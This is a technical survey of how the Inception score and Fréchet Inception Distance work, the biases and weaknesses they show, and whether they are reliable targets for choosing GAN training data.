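# Whether the Inception score and other GAN evaluation metrics are reliable targets for choosing training data

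## Background: measuring a generator and choosing its training data

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that produces new images resembling those in its training set. Researchers usually judge its output with automatic scores, chiefly the Inception score (IS) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), each of which reduces a set of generated images to one number. Some methods also use such a score to decide which training images to keep. A score that is good enough for comparing finished models may still be a poor guide to choosing data, partly because of how GANs learn and partly because any measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it.

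### How a GAN learns

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random noise $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that an image $x$ came from the training set rather than the generator. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Competition improves both sides until nobody can tell forged notes from real ones.

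Training alternates between two steps. The training program first draws a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator to label them more accurately. It then draws fresh noise and adjusts the generator so that the current discriminator accepts more of its images. Both steps act on the same quantity, which the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises:

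$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first average is over real images and the second is over noise. The generator appears only in the second, so no training image affects it directly. Terashita, Ohashi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks* that a training image can therefore harm the generator only through the discriminator, which makes the image's effect harder to trace than in an ordinary classifier.

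Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator converges to the distribution of the real data if the discriminator has unlimited capacity and reaches its best response at every step. The discriminator can then do no better than output 1/2 for every image. Real networks do not satisfy these conditions. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the problem is nonconvex in the generator's parameters and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the classical convergence guarantees do not apply. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example of failure to converge. One player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$, the other chooses $y$ to minimise $-xy$, and gradient descent circles the solution at zero without reaching it. Another common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces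 the same few images whatever noise it receives.

### Why the losses do not measure image quality

A loss is the quantity a network is trained to reduce. For a classifier, a falling loss on fresh data suggests that it is improving. But a GAN generator's loss measures only how well the generator fools the current discriminator, which keeps changing.

If a discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 1/2 for every image, the formula above gives $-\log 4$, the same value as for a perfect generator, even if the actual generator produces static. Conversely, a very accurate discriminator can reject nearly every generated image, keeping the generator's loss high while the images steadily improve.

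Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (*Wasserstein GAN*, 2017) saw this second pattern in practice. They trained standard GANs on photographs of bedrooms and plotted an error estimate, derived from the discriminator's loss, beside samples from each stage of training. With a convolutional generator, the samples improved while the estimate rose or stayed flat, often close to its ceiling of $\log 2$, about 0.69. On a toy dataset of points arranged in a ring, *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) reports similar loss curves for successful training and for mode collapse. The average loss was lower when training diverged than when it converged. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) adds that practitioners cannot tell from oscillating losses when to stop training.

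Arjovsky and his co-authors proposed a different loss, an estimate of the work needed to reshape the generated distribution into the real one. Its curve followed visual quality within a training run, but they declined to offer it as a general way of evaluating generators because its scale depends on the architecture of the critic (their version of the discriminator). They also noted that when the critic's capacity is limited, the gap between the estimate and the true distance is unknown. Someone comparing two training sets could avoid the first problem by keeping the architecture fixed, but the second would remain.

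### Scores from outside the game

Researchers therefore wanted a way to evaluate generators that played no part in training them. Goodfellow and colleagues had fitted a smooth density to their generated samples and computed how probable the test images were under it, but they acknowledged that this method had high variance and worked badly in high dimensions. Salimans and colleagues tried the obvious alternative, human judges. Paid annotators correctly classified 78.7% of a set of small photographs, half real and half generated, while the researchers themselves got more than 95% right. Annotators also became much better at spotting flaws when they received feedback on their mistakes, so a model's evaluation depended on who judged it and how the task was set up.

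Salimans and his co-authors proposed the Inception score, which uses Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. FID followed in 2017 and uses the same network's internal features. According to *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026), FID has since replaced the Inception score as the usual metric.

Such scores are meant to measure both fidelity, which is how realistic individual images are, and diversity, which is how much of the variety of real images the generated set covers. A generator that repeats one flawless picture of a dog has high fidelity but almost no diversity. IS and FID combine both properties into one number, while precision and recall measure them separately. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) describes precision as how often generated features lie near real ones, and recall as how much of the real feature distribution the generated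 features cover.

Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, because shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes most pixel values but nothing a viewer cares about. Researchers instead pass every image through a pretrained network and compare the output vectors, whose coordinates are called features. A score built on these features can't detect differences in anything the network discards. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) treats FID as a convenient proxy in feature space rather than an exact distance between the underlying image distributions. Most scores also need a reference set of real images to compare with the generated ones. This is often the training set itself, which becomes a problem when researchers delete images from it.

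Researchers also use these scores to evaluate newer kinds of generator. Diffusion models begin with noise and remove it over many steps, while one-step generators turn noise into an image in a single pass. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) ranks both kinds by FID and IS, and *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) states its score in its title. Other papers measure distances in several feature spaces. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) averages distances over five, and *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) uses distances in many for both training and evaluation. Much of the recent evidence about the scores therefore comes from models that are not GANs. This evidence applies well to GANs when it concerns how a score is calculated, but less certainly when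 it concerns how a model trains.

### Choosing the training images

Data selection means choosing which images to keep in a training set or remove from it. The clearest reason to remove an image is that it is mislabelled. A class-conditional generator trained on wolves labelled "husky" learns the wrong features for huskies. Near-copies of one image can also bias the generator's output towards that image. The case for removing atypical images is less clear. DeVries, Drozdzal and Taylor (2020), in *Instance Selection for GANs*, argue that dataset collection is noisy, that many popular datasets were never meant for training generators, and that a network of limited capacity wastes some of that capacity on sparse regions of the data, which it will render badly anyway.

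They illustrate this with ImageNet's red foxes. The most typical images are all cropped closely around the face, while the least typical show odd viewpoints or partly hidden foxes. A generator that imitates the least typical images may well produce unpleasant pictures. But those images still show foxes, so deleting them from the training data raises fidelity and reduces diversity.

Researchers can select training images before or after a first training run. Filtering beforehand ranks images by something computable without a trained generator, such as how close each one lies to its neighbours in feature space. To remove images afterwards, researchers use the trained GAN to estimate how a chosen score would have changed without each image, then delete the images that harm the score most and retrain. *Data Cleansing for GANs* (Terashita, Ohashi and Hara, 2025) calls an image whose removal improves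 performance a harmful instance, and the change in the score its influence on the metric. It uses scores other than the GAN's loss because GAN losses do not reliably reflect the quality of what the generator makes. "Harmful" therefore means harmful according to a particular score, and an image that lowers IS may not affect FID.

### Reading a score and targeting it

Researchers target a score when they use it to decide what to do next, rather than only computing it after training a model for independent reasons. Data cleansing of the kind just described targets the score by design. Filtering by typicality doesn't have to, but it can easily end up doing so. DeVries and colleagues compared several feature spaces for their filter and chose the Inception network's because it gave the best results, on scores that used the same network. They acknowledged that this overlap might give their method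 an advantage. They guarded against a cruder advantage by keeping the original training set as the reference set, since a generator could match the reduced set more easily.

When Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception score, they recommended it as a rough guide for evaluating models trained by some other criterion. They warned that optimising it directly would yield adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit a classifier's mistakes.

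Their warning is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A score may track quality only until people start optimising for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several ways this can happen. Drafting basketball players by height alone will produce some good players, but height and skill are imperfectly correlated, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best. A worse case arises when strong optimisation goes outside the range in which anyone observed the correlation. The same can happen slowly to a whole field. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), writing about a different kind of score, notes that a validity check applies to the systems that existed when researchers made it, and that systems built to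 raise the score are a different population.

The effect of over-optimising a measure depends on the measure's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is now the true goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy. They represent harder optimisation by raising a threshold $m$ and considering only cases where $M$ exceeds it.

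Suppose that the goal $G$ and the discrepancy $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed, with variances $a > b$. The expected goal then grows like $\frac{a}{a+b}\,m$. If $a$ is three times $b$, about three quarters of the measured gain is a gain in the goal, even though the correlation between measure and goal among the surviving cases falls to zero. They call this outcome benign. In another of their examples, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, so very large errors are not especially rare, and it tends to be large where the goal is small. Pushing the measure up then drives the goal down to its minimum. They leave the question of which tails occur in real applications to future work, so for image scores the answer has to come from experiments.

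### What a target has to satisfy

For the score to be a reliable target, an improvement in it must first mean better images. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) uses FID as its standard measure but adds precision and recall because FID is not always a perfect indicator of perceptual quality. Which images are better also depends on how much a user values realism relative to variety, and FID's weighting may not suit every user. When DeVries and colleagues filtered their data, FID improved although recall fell slightly, because the gain in realism outweighed the loss of variety in FID's formula.

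The score must also detect the small effect of a few training images, and chance variation makes this difficult. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 copies of one diffusion-type model with different random seeds and scored ten sets of samples from each. The copies' average FIDs ranged from 33.75 to 35.42, with a standard deviation of 0.44, or about 1.3%. That is 3.2 times the spread from drawing new samples from a single trained network. Changing only the order of the training images produced a standard deviation of 0.22.

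With that much variation between runs, if removing some images improved FID by 0.1 in such a model, it would take roughly 155 training runs with the images and 155 without them before the difference reached twice its standard error. Reusing the same seeds in both arms may help a great deal. When Dufour and his co-authors fixed every seed, leaving only rounding differences between processors, the standard deviation fell to 0.047. But such a comparison measures the effect for only one seed, and images that look harmful under that seed may not look harmful under another. GANs may be more or less noisy than the models in this experiment.

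Finally, the score must stay valid when a procedure searches for ways to improve it. FID is vulnerable because it compares only the means and covariances of the features. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, adjusted the pixels of 512 images of pure noise until those two statistics matched those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise but scored 24.7, while real photographs held out from the reference set scored 58.6 (lower is better, and even real images score badly in small sets). Deleting training photographs gives much less control over the score than editing pixels does, because a selection procedure can exploit this weakness only through the images a generator produces after retraining on the remaining photographs.

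## How the Inception score works and what it ignores

The Inception score (IS) depends only on generated images and a classifier. Given an image $x$, the Inception network outputs 1,000 probabilities, written $p(y|x)$, one for each ImageNet class $y$. Salimans and colleagues wanted these probabilities to have two properties. For a single image they should concentrate on one or a few classes, since a picture of a recognisable object is easy to classify. Averaged over all the images they should spread across many classes, since a good generator makes varied pictures. If $p(y)$ stands for that average, the score is

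$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\big]\Big)$$

### From class probabilities to a score

To compute the score, a program runs the classifier on every generated image and averages the results to get $p(y)$. For each image it then calculates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the image's probabilities differ from the average:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)) = \sum_y p(y|x)\,\ln\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}$$

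An image gets zero if its class probabilities exactly match the average over the set. It gets a large value if the classifier confidently assigns it to a class that is uncommon in the set. The program takes the mean of these values over all images and raises $e$ to that power. Salimans and his co-authors added the exponential to make the values easier to compare. They advised using about 50,000 images because the formula partly measures diversity.

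Splitting the logarithm into two parts gives a more revealing form. The part with $\ln p(y|x)$ averages to $-H(y|x)$, where $H(y|x)$ is the mean entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty: it is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. In the part with $\ln p(y)$, averaging $p(y|x)$ over the images gives $p(y)$ again, which leaves $H(y)$, the entropy of the average. So

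$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = H(y) - H(y|x)$$

*A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) identifies this difference as the mutual information between image and label, which is how much knowing the image reduces uncertainty about the class. Mutual information is never negative, so the score is at least 1. Since $H(y)$ is at most $\ln 1000$ and $H(y|x)$ is at least zero, the score is at most 1,000. According to *Poolformer* (2025), a score of 1 means the classifier makes the same prediction for every image, whether the images are all shapeless blurs or all the same high-quality portrait, and a score of 1,000 means it is certain about each image and every class comes up equally often.

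Exponentiating an entropy converts it into an effective number of equally likely classes. The Inception score is therefore the effective number of classes in the whole set of images, divided by the effective number that remain plausible for a typical image. If the images are spread evenly over 200 classes and the classifier typically splits its probability evenly among 4, the score is 50. The score would also be 50 if the generator covered only 50 classes evenly and the classifier assigned each image to a single class with certainty.

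A score near the top of the range does not prove that images are good. Barratt and Sharma altered generated images until they scored 900, but the images looked no more natural. Salimans and colleagues had called the score only a rough guide, and they reported that a closely related quantity worked less well as a training objective than as an evaluation measure.

### Ambiguous images

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog. If half the generated images get probabilities of (1, 0) and half get (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), each image's probabilities have a divergence of $\ln 2$ from that average, and the score is 2, the maximum for two classes.

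Now suppose a third of the images are realistic but ambiguous, such as a cat and a dog side by side or an animal seen from behind, and the classifier gives them (0.5, 0.5). It is certain about the rest, half of which are cats and half dogs. The average is still (0.5, 0.5), so the ambiguous images have zero divergence from it. The mean divergence falls to $\frac{2}{3}\ln 2$ and the score to $2^{2/3}$, about 1.59. Dropping the ambiguous images raises the score back to 2, a gain of 26%, even though they were realistic. If some training images had taught the generator to make such pictures, those training images would look harmful when judged by the score.

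Ambiguity can also be a real fault. Generators sometimes produce blends that belong to no class, and *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that a large number of these lowers the classifier's confidence and hence the Inception score. Removing the training images behind such blends would be an improvement. But the score is calculated only from each image's class probabilities, so a good photograph of two animals and a malformed hybrid can affect the score equally. Precision, which the paper also uses, is more likely to distinguish them because it measures whether generated images lie near real ones.

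This problem also occurs with more than two classes. Unless all the generated images have the same divergence, some fall below the mean, and removing one of those from a large set raises the score. A search guided by the score will therefore nearly always find an image to delete. Data cleansing can produce this effect only indirectly, because it deletes training images rather than generated ones.

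### Real data, variety within a class, and copying

The formula does not use real images. If a real dataset had three cats for every dog, all easy to classify, a generator that reproduced it perfectly would score about 1.75, while one that wrongly made equal numbers of cats and dogs would score 2. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) proposed a Mode Score that includes the label distribution of the training data. However, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2017) proved in *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* that the added terms cancel, so the Mode Score equals the Inception score.

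Barratt and Sharma constructed a one-dimensional case in which the true distribution scores lower than an unrealistic generator, even with the right class proportions. The "images" are single numbers from two equally common classes, normally distributed around −1 and 1 with a variance of 2, and the classifier is the best possible one for these data. The classes overlap so much that the classifier is unsure about most real values, and the true distribution scores only about 1.22. A generator that picks numbers uniformly between −100 and 100 scores about 1.97 because nearly all its output lies far from the overlap. A generator that output only plus and minus infinity would score highest.

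In 2016, real images had higher Inception scores than any of the generators that Salimans and colleagues tested. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 232 for 50,000 real ImageNet validation images, which the classifier had not seen in training, and scores between 257 and 319 for the generators in its main comparison. Yet people preferred the real photographs to the output of the strongest generator in the paper's preference study. *IDEAL* (2026), a paper on image generation, says that the Inception score emphasises classification confidence, which need not reflect realism. If a generator already scores above 232, choosing training data to raise its score further moves that score away from the value for real photographs.

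The formula also ignores variety within a class. A generator that only repeated one unmistakable picture for each of the 1,000 classes would reach the maximum score of 1,000. Zhou and his co-authors make the same point about collapse within a class, and when they simulated the loss of whole classes, the score generally fell as more of them disappeared. The score can therefore detect that a generator has stopped making foxes, but it may well rise if the generator shows only their faces, because close-up faces are easier to classify. This is a serious defect when the score is used to decide whether to remove atypical images.

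The Inception score also does not penalise a generator for copying its training set, and on ImageNet a generator that memorised the training images would score higher than one that made new photographs of equal quality. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) reports a score of 377 for ImageNet's training images at 256×256 pixels, against 234 for its validation images. Both sets are real photographs of the same classes, but the Inception network was trained on the training images and so classifies them with more confidence.

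### Images from other datasets

Researchers have often applied the score to generators that never trained on ImageNet, usually ones trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds, cats and trucks. Salimans and colleagues reported that the score correlated well with human ratings on this dataset. The Inception network has classes for several cat breeds but no general class for cats. It divides the probability among the breeds, so its prediction for a clear image of a cat can look uncertain. Barratt and Sharma found that the network's ten most frequent predictions for CIFAR-10 images included sorrel, milk can and fox squirrel.

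They also measured how uncertain the predictions were, using entropy in bits. A thousand equally likely classes would give about 10 bits. The mean was 1.97 bits for ImageNet validation images, 4.66 for CIFAR-10 training images and 6.51 for random pixels, equivalent to roughly 4, 25 and 91 equally likely classes. The entropy for real CIFAR-10 photographs is therefore closer to that for random pixels than to that for ImageNet photographs, which undermines the use of $H(y|x)$ as a sign of quality on CIFAR-10.

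The uncertainty also differs between classes. Zhou and colleagues found a mean entropy of 2.14 for real CIFAR-10 trucks and 3.80 for real birds, using natural logarithms. Other things being equal, a procedure that deletes images to raise the score would therefore tend to delete real birds before real trucks. Zhou's team also tracked $H(y)$ during GAN training. It should rise as the generated images become more diverse, but it usually fell. They concluded that the Inception score mainly tracks diversity, and that there was no reliable evidence that it measures the quality of individual images. This conclusion rests largely on CIFAR-10, and the case for the score is stronger on ImageNet, where the classifier's classes match those of the dataset.

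Barratt and Sharma recommended using a classifier trained on the same dataset as the generator, which solves the problem of mismatched classes. Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave predictions with an entropy below 0.05 for 99.6% of the real images, so the score no longer penalized images of birds. But the score still doesn't detect collapse within a class, and the classifier is trained on the same images that a generator might copy.

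*Benchmarking Vanilla GAN, DCGAN, and WGAN Architectures for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) still applies the score to medical scans, which are very different from the images in ImageNet's classes, though it describes the measure as exploratory and also reports other metrics. *iADD* (2026) keeps the name but replaces the Inception network with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It converts the coordinates of CLIP's image vectors into probabilities as if each coordinate were a class. Because the coordinates are not classes, the result has a different meaning from the original score and cannot be compared with it.

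### Which network, how many images and in what order

Even with the standard classifier, the score depends on which version of the Inception network is used. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with three versions and got 9.7, 10.9 and 11.2, although all three had ImageNet accuracies between 75.6% and 77.7%. One had an older architecture, but the two that shared an architecture still differed by 11%. Barratt and Sharma observed that differences this large could explain the higher scores of many models thought to be better. They also noted that the most widely used code relied on an unusual version of the network with 1,008 classes.

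Someone comparing two training sets can address this by using the same copy of the network throughout. A shift that affected every set of images equally would then not affect the comparison. Barratt and Sharma scored only real images, so their experiment doesn't show whether two copies would also rank two generators differently.

The original procedure divides 50,000 images into ten groups of 5,000, scores each group and averages the results. The number of groups affects the final score. For CIFAR-10, Barratt and Sharma got 9.91 with all the images in one group and 9.81 with twenty groups. They proposed calculating $p(y)$ from the entire set and leaving out the exponential, so that the average would no longer depend on the grouping.

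Small samples of images lower the score because chance makes some classes too common and others too rare. This makes the estimated $p(y)$ less even than the true one, so $H(y)$ comes out too low. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) shows that the error in the logarithm of the score shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ images, and that its size depends on the generator. The error is about $999/(2N)$ if the images are spread evenly over 1,000 classes and the classifier is certain of each one, but zero if the generator always produces the same image. In the first case, the score is about 10% too low with 5,000 images and 1% too low with 50,000.

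The paper concludes that scores from finite samples can't be meaningfully compared, and corrects the error by extrapolating to an infinite sample. This conclusion seems too strict for data cleansing, because two generators whose training sets differ by a few images probably have nearly the same error, which mostly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The paper's objection is stronger when heavy filtering has changed how many classes the generator covers.

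Resolution also affects the score, as *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) illustrates. DeVries and colleagues scored the same ImageNet validation images at 64, 128 and 256 pixels and got 59, 148 and 226 respectively. The classifier had less detail to work with in the smaller versions.

Barratt and Sharma measured a score of only about 64 for the ImageNet validation images, far below the 226 to 234 that other researchers have found at 256 pixels. The order of the images may explain the gap better than low resolution does. Barratt (2017), in *inception score pytorch*, published code that cuts the images into consecutive groups without shuffling them. If the validation images came in class order, each group of 5,000 would contain only about 100 of the 1,000 classes, which would greatly reduce $H(y)$. The groups' scores would also vary a good deal, and they did have a standard deviation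 of about 8, compared with 0.15 for CIFAR-10. Low resolution is also possible, but it fits poorly with the predictions' entropy of 1.97 bits, which should give a score near $1000/2^{1.97}$, or 255, when the classes are evenly spread. The image-order explanation is an inference from the code and the numbers, so the 64 should not be compared with later figures as if the same procedure had produced both. torch-fidelity, a current tool for computing such scores, shuffles the images by default.

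## How Fréchet Inception Distance and related scores work and what they ignore

Unlike the Inception score, FID compares generated images with real ones. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it as an improvement on that score. FID uses the 2,048 features that the Inception network computes one step before its class outputs, so it is sensitive to ImageNet's classes too.

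### From images to a distance

To compute FID, a program resizes every image to 299×299 pixels, the size of Inception's training images, and runs the network on it. Each image becomes a vector of 2,048 numbers. The program averages the vectors of the real images to get their mean $\mu_r$. It also computes their covariance matrix $\Sigma_r$, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. It does the same for the generated images to get $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$. The score is

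$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The first term measures how far apart the two averages are, and the second measures how much the two sets differ in spread and correlation. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, give a more physical reading. If each set of features is a Gaussian cloud of points, FID is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one cloud would have to travel to form the other.

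With a single feature, the covariance matrices are just the variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$. The second term becomes $s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2s_1s_2$, so the whole formula reduces to

$$(m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2$$

Suppose the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in generated ones. The distance is $1^2 + 0^2 = 1$. Now suppose that retraining without atypical images moves the generator's mean to 4.5 and narrows its standard deviation to 1.5. The distance halves to $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, although the generator's output is a quarter less varied. DeVries and colleagues got a similar result when their filter improved FID but lowered recall. The formula fixes how much a more accurate mean can make up for a narrower spread, and a user may weigh the two differently.

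### Different images with the same mean and covariance

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* limits the comparison to means and covariances "for practical reasons". Two very different distributions can agree on both. For example, a variable that equals +1 or −1 with equal chance has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and so does a standard normal variable. The distance computed from these is $(0-0)^2 + (1-1)^2 = 0$, even though the normal variable is most often close to 0 and the other variable never is.

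Chen uses this construction in many dimensions to prove that for every distribution whose features vary at all, there is a different distribution at an FID of zero from it. Collecting more images doesn't expose the difference. Chen compared the features of real CIFAR-10 photographs with a two-humped distribution that had the same mean and covariance. With 2,000 samples in each set, the FID was 24.5, compared with 24.3 between two sets of real features. With 25,000 samples, the FIDs were 2.00 and 1.99.

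That test altered features, and there might have been no actual image that could produce such features. Chen's experiment with optimised noise, published in August 2026, showed that actual images could. The 512 noise images scored 24.7, while the 512 held-out photographs scored 58.6. A repeat with CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for noise and 76.0 for real photographs.

The comparison with held-out photographs favours the noise in one respect, because Chen fitted the noise to the same photographs that later served as the reference set. The experiment shows that a good FID doesn't require recognisable images, but not that ordinary training leads to anything like this noise.

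### Why the number of images matters

A perfect generator would have an FID of zero if it were scored on infinitely many images. With a finite sample, the estimated mean and covariance differ from the true ones by chance. These errors don't cancel, because the formula squares differences and can never go below zero. The 2,048×2,048 covariance matrix alone has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate.

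As with the Inception score, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ images:

$$\mathrm{FID}_N \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

In Chen's figures for real CIFAR-10 features, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of images. Both samples come from the same photographs, so the true distance is zero and the whole score is error. Multiplying the score by the number of images gives about 48,600 at 2,000 images and 49,750 at 25,000.

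*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* reports that $K$, the slope of FID against $1/N$ for $N$ generated images, varies greatly between models, so agreeing on a sample size is not enough to make scores comparable. The ranking of two independently trained GANs with identical architectures changed with the number of images. To estimate FID for an infinite sample, the paper computes it at 15 sample sizes from 5,000 to 50,000 images, fits a straight line against $1/N$ and takes the line's value at $1/N = 0$.

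*Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) proves that no estimator of FID is unbiased for all distributions. It also gives a one-dimensional example in which the bias ranks the worse of two generators first. The real data follow a standard normal distribution. One generator reproduces it exactly, while the other has a standard deviation of $1 - 1/m$, where $m$ is the number of samples. With ten samples from each generator and unlimited real data, the second generator's standard deviation is 0.9, and the paper's formula gives an expected score of about 0.155 for the perfect generator and 0.140 for the narrower one, although the true distances are 0 and 0.01. The narrower generator gets the lower, better score because its samples vary less, so its estimated mean and standard deviation have smaller errors.

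The same thing can happen with image features. Chen took 2,500 real feature vectors, moved each one 10% of the way towards the average, and compared them with 2,500 others. The FID fell slightly, from 19.50 to 19.43, when it should have risen. Removing atypical training images is likely to narrow a generator's output in a similar way.

A larger example from Bińkowski and his co-authors used 2,048 dimensions and simulated features. The true distances of two models from the target were 1123.0 and 1114.8, so the second was better. With 50,000 samples, the estimates averaged 1133.7 and 1136.2, with standard deviations of only 0.2 and 0.5, and the worse model got the better score in all 100 trials. Repeating the calculation at that sample size would have made a researcher more confident in the wrong ranking. With 100,000 samples, the ranking was correct every time.

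These results matter more for small changes to a training set than for large ones. For a well-known face generator, *Effectively Unbiased FID* measured an average FID of 4.33 with 50,000 images and a standard deviation of 0.04 between samples. The standard deviation doesn't include the error $K/N$, which is nearly the same in every sample, so a gain of 0.2 can look more convincing than it is. If real and generated images contribute equally to the error in Chen's CIFAR-10 figures, using only 50,000 generated images adds about 0.5 to the score. A generator with a $K$ that is 10% smaller would then have an FID about 0.05 lower without being any better.

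As with the Inception score, these errors probably mostly cancel when two training sets differ by only a few images. After heavy filtering, researchers should compare extrapolated scores, or at least check that the ranking stays the same at several sample sizes.

### Resizing and compression

How a program resizes images to 299×299 pixels can change FID by more than a new model does. To shrink a picture properly, the program has to average neighbouring pixels over a large enough area. Otherwise, fine detail turns into jagged edges and false patterns, which is called aliasing.

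In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) shrank the same photographs of faces from 1,024 pixels to 299 with several common tools, then computed the FID between each version and one made with a good method. Since every version showed the same photographs, the scores should have been close to zero. A second good method gave 0.64. The default methods in TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main machine-learning libraries, gave 4.34 and 4.36, and picking out single pixels gave 7.43. The FIDs of recent generators at the time typically differed by less than 1 on this dataset.

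Much of the problem disappears when researchers process real and generated images the same way. The face generator StyleGAN2 had an FID of 2.98 when Parmar and his colleagues used the good method for both sets, and 2.75 when they used PyTorch's default for both. Its FID was 7.45 when they used the good method for real images and PyTorch's default for generated ones. FIDs from different papers are therefore comparable only if the processing was the same. Even with consistent processing, the choice of method could change which model, or which stage of training, came out best in their tests.

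Compression has similar effects. Saving real face images as JPEGs at a common quality setting of 75 gave them an FID of about 21 from the originals, although people could hardly see a difference. StyleGAN2 scored around 3. A generator trained on church photographs that were already JPEGs scored 4.00. Lightly compressing its images removed information but improved the score to 3.48, because the generator had not fully learned to imitate the traces of compression in its training data.

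Parmar's team also shrank the face photographs used for training to 256 pixels with different methods and trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version. The models trained on aliased images had average FIDs between 4.82 and 5.13, while those trained on properly shrunk images averaged 6.21. The researchers suggest that the better images retain more detail and are harder to imitate. Anyone who used FID to choose between these training sets would have picked the worse images. A procedure that deletes single images might likewise favour certain images because of how a camera or website had processed them, though the team didn't test this.

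FID's sensitivity to JPEG compression shows that the Inception features respond to some fine details, including ones that people barely notice. This complicates a common criticism of those features. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, argue that training a network to recognise objects makes it insensitive to texture, sharpness and small local faults, since a blurred dog must still be labelled a dog. The network also averages its features over all positions in the image, so a malformed paw in one corner has little effect on the final vector. The paper also cites the information-theory theorem that features computed from an image can't contain more information about its quality than the image does, but this doesn't determine how much is lost. For data selection, the problem is that the score's sensitivity to a flaw may have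 little to do with how visible the flaw is.

### How the reference set changes what lowers FID

FID measures distance from a particular set of real images, so the same change to a generator can improve the score with one reference set and worsen it with another. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak tested this in May 2026 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model. They raised the number of noise-removal steps from 15 to 50, which generally improves the images according to ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences. At each setting, they generated one image for every image in a reference set, using prompts matched to that set.

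As the number of steps increased, FID improved when measured against two sets of face photographs. It got worse against ImageNet and two collections of captioned everyday scenes, COCO and Flickr30K, and hardly changed against MJHQ-30K, a set chosen for its aesthetic appeal.

Lee and Pak described each reference set by two numbers. The first is the average logarithm of the distance from each image to its 80th nearest neighbour in feature space, which measures how tightly the images cluster. The second, the effective rank, measures how many directions the features spread over. Face photographs cluster tightly and spread over fewer directions. Differences in clustering accounted for 71% of the variation between datasets in how FID responded to additional steps, and differences in effective rank for 66%. These percentages are uncertain because there were only six datasets, and the prompts differed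 between datasets as well as the reference images.

The table shows the share of the variation in FID that precision (fidelity) and recall (diversity) could each account for across the eight step settings.

| Reference set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | 99% | 67% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 95% | 0% |
| MJHQ-30K | 73% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 69% | 95% |
| COCO | 68% | 83% |
| Flickr30K | 31% | 85% |

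FID mostly followed fidelity on the face datasets and diversity on the more varied ones. The direction of the score's response still depended on the reference set when Lee and Pak replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network trained without class labels, or replaced the Fréchet distance with another measure.

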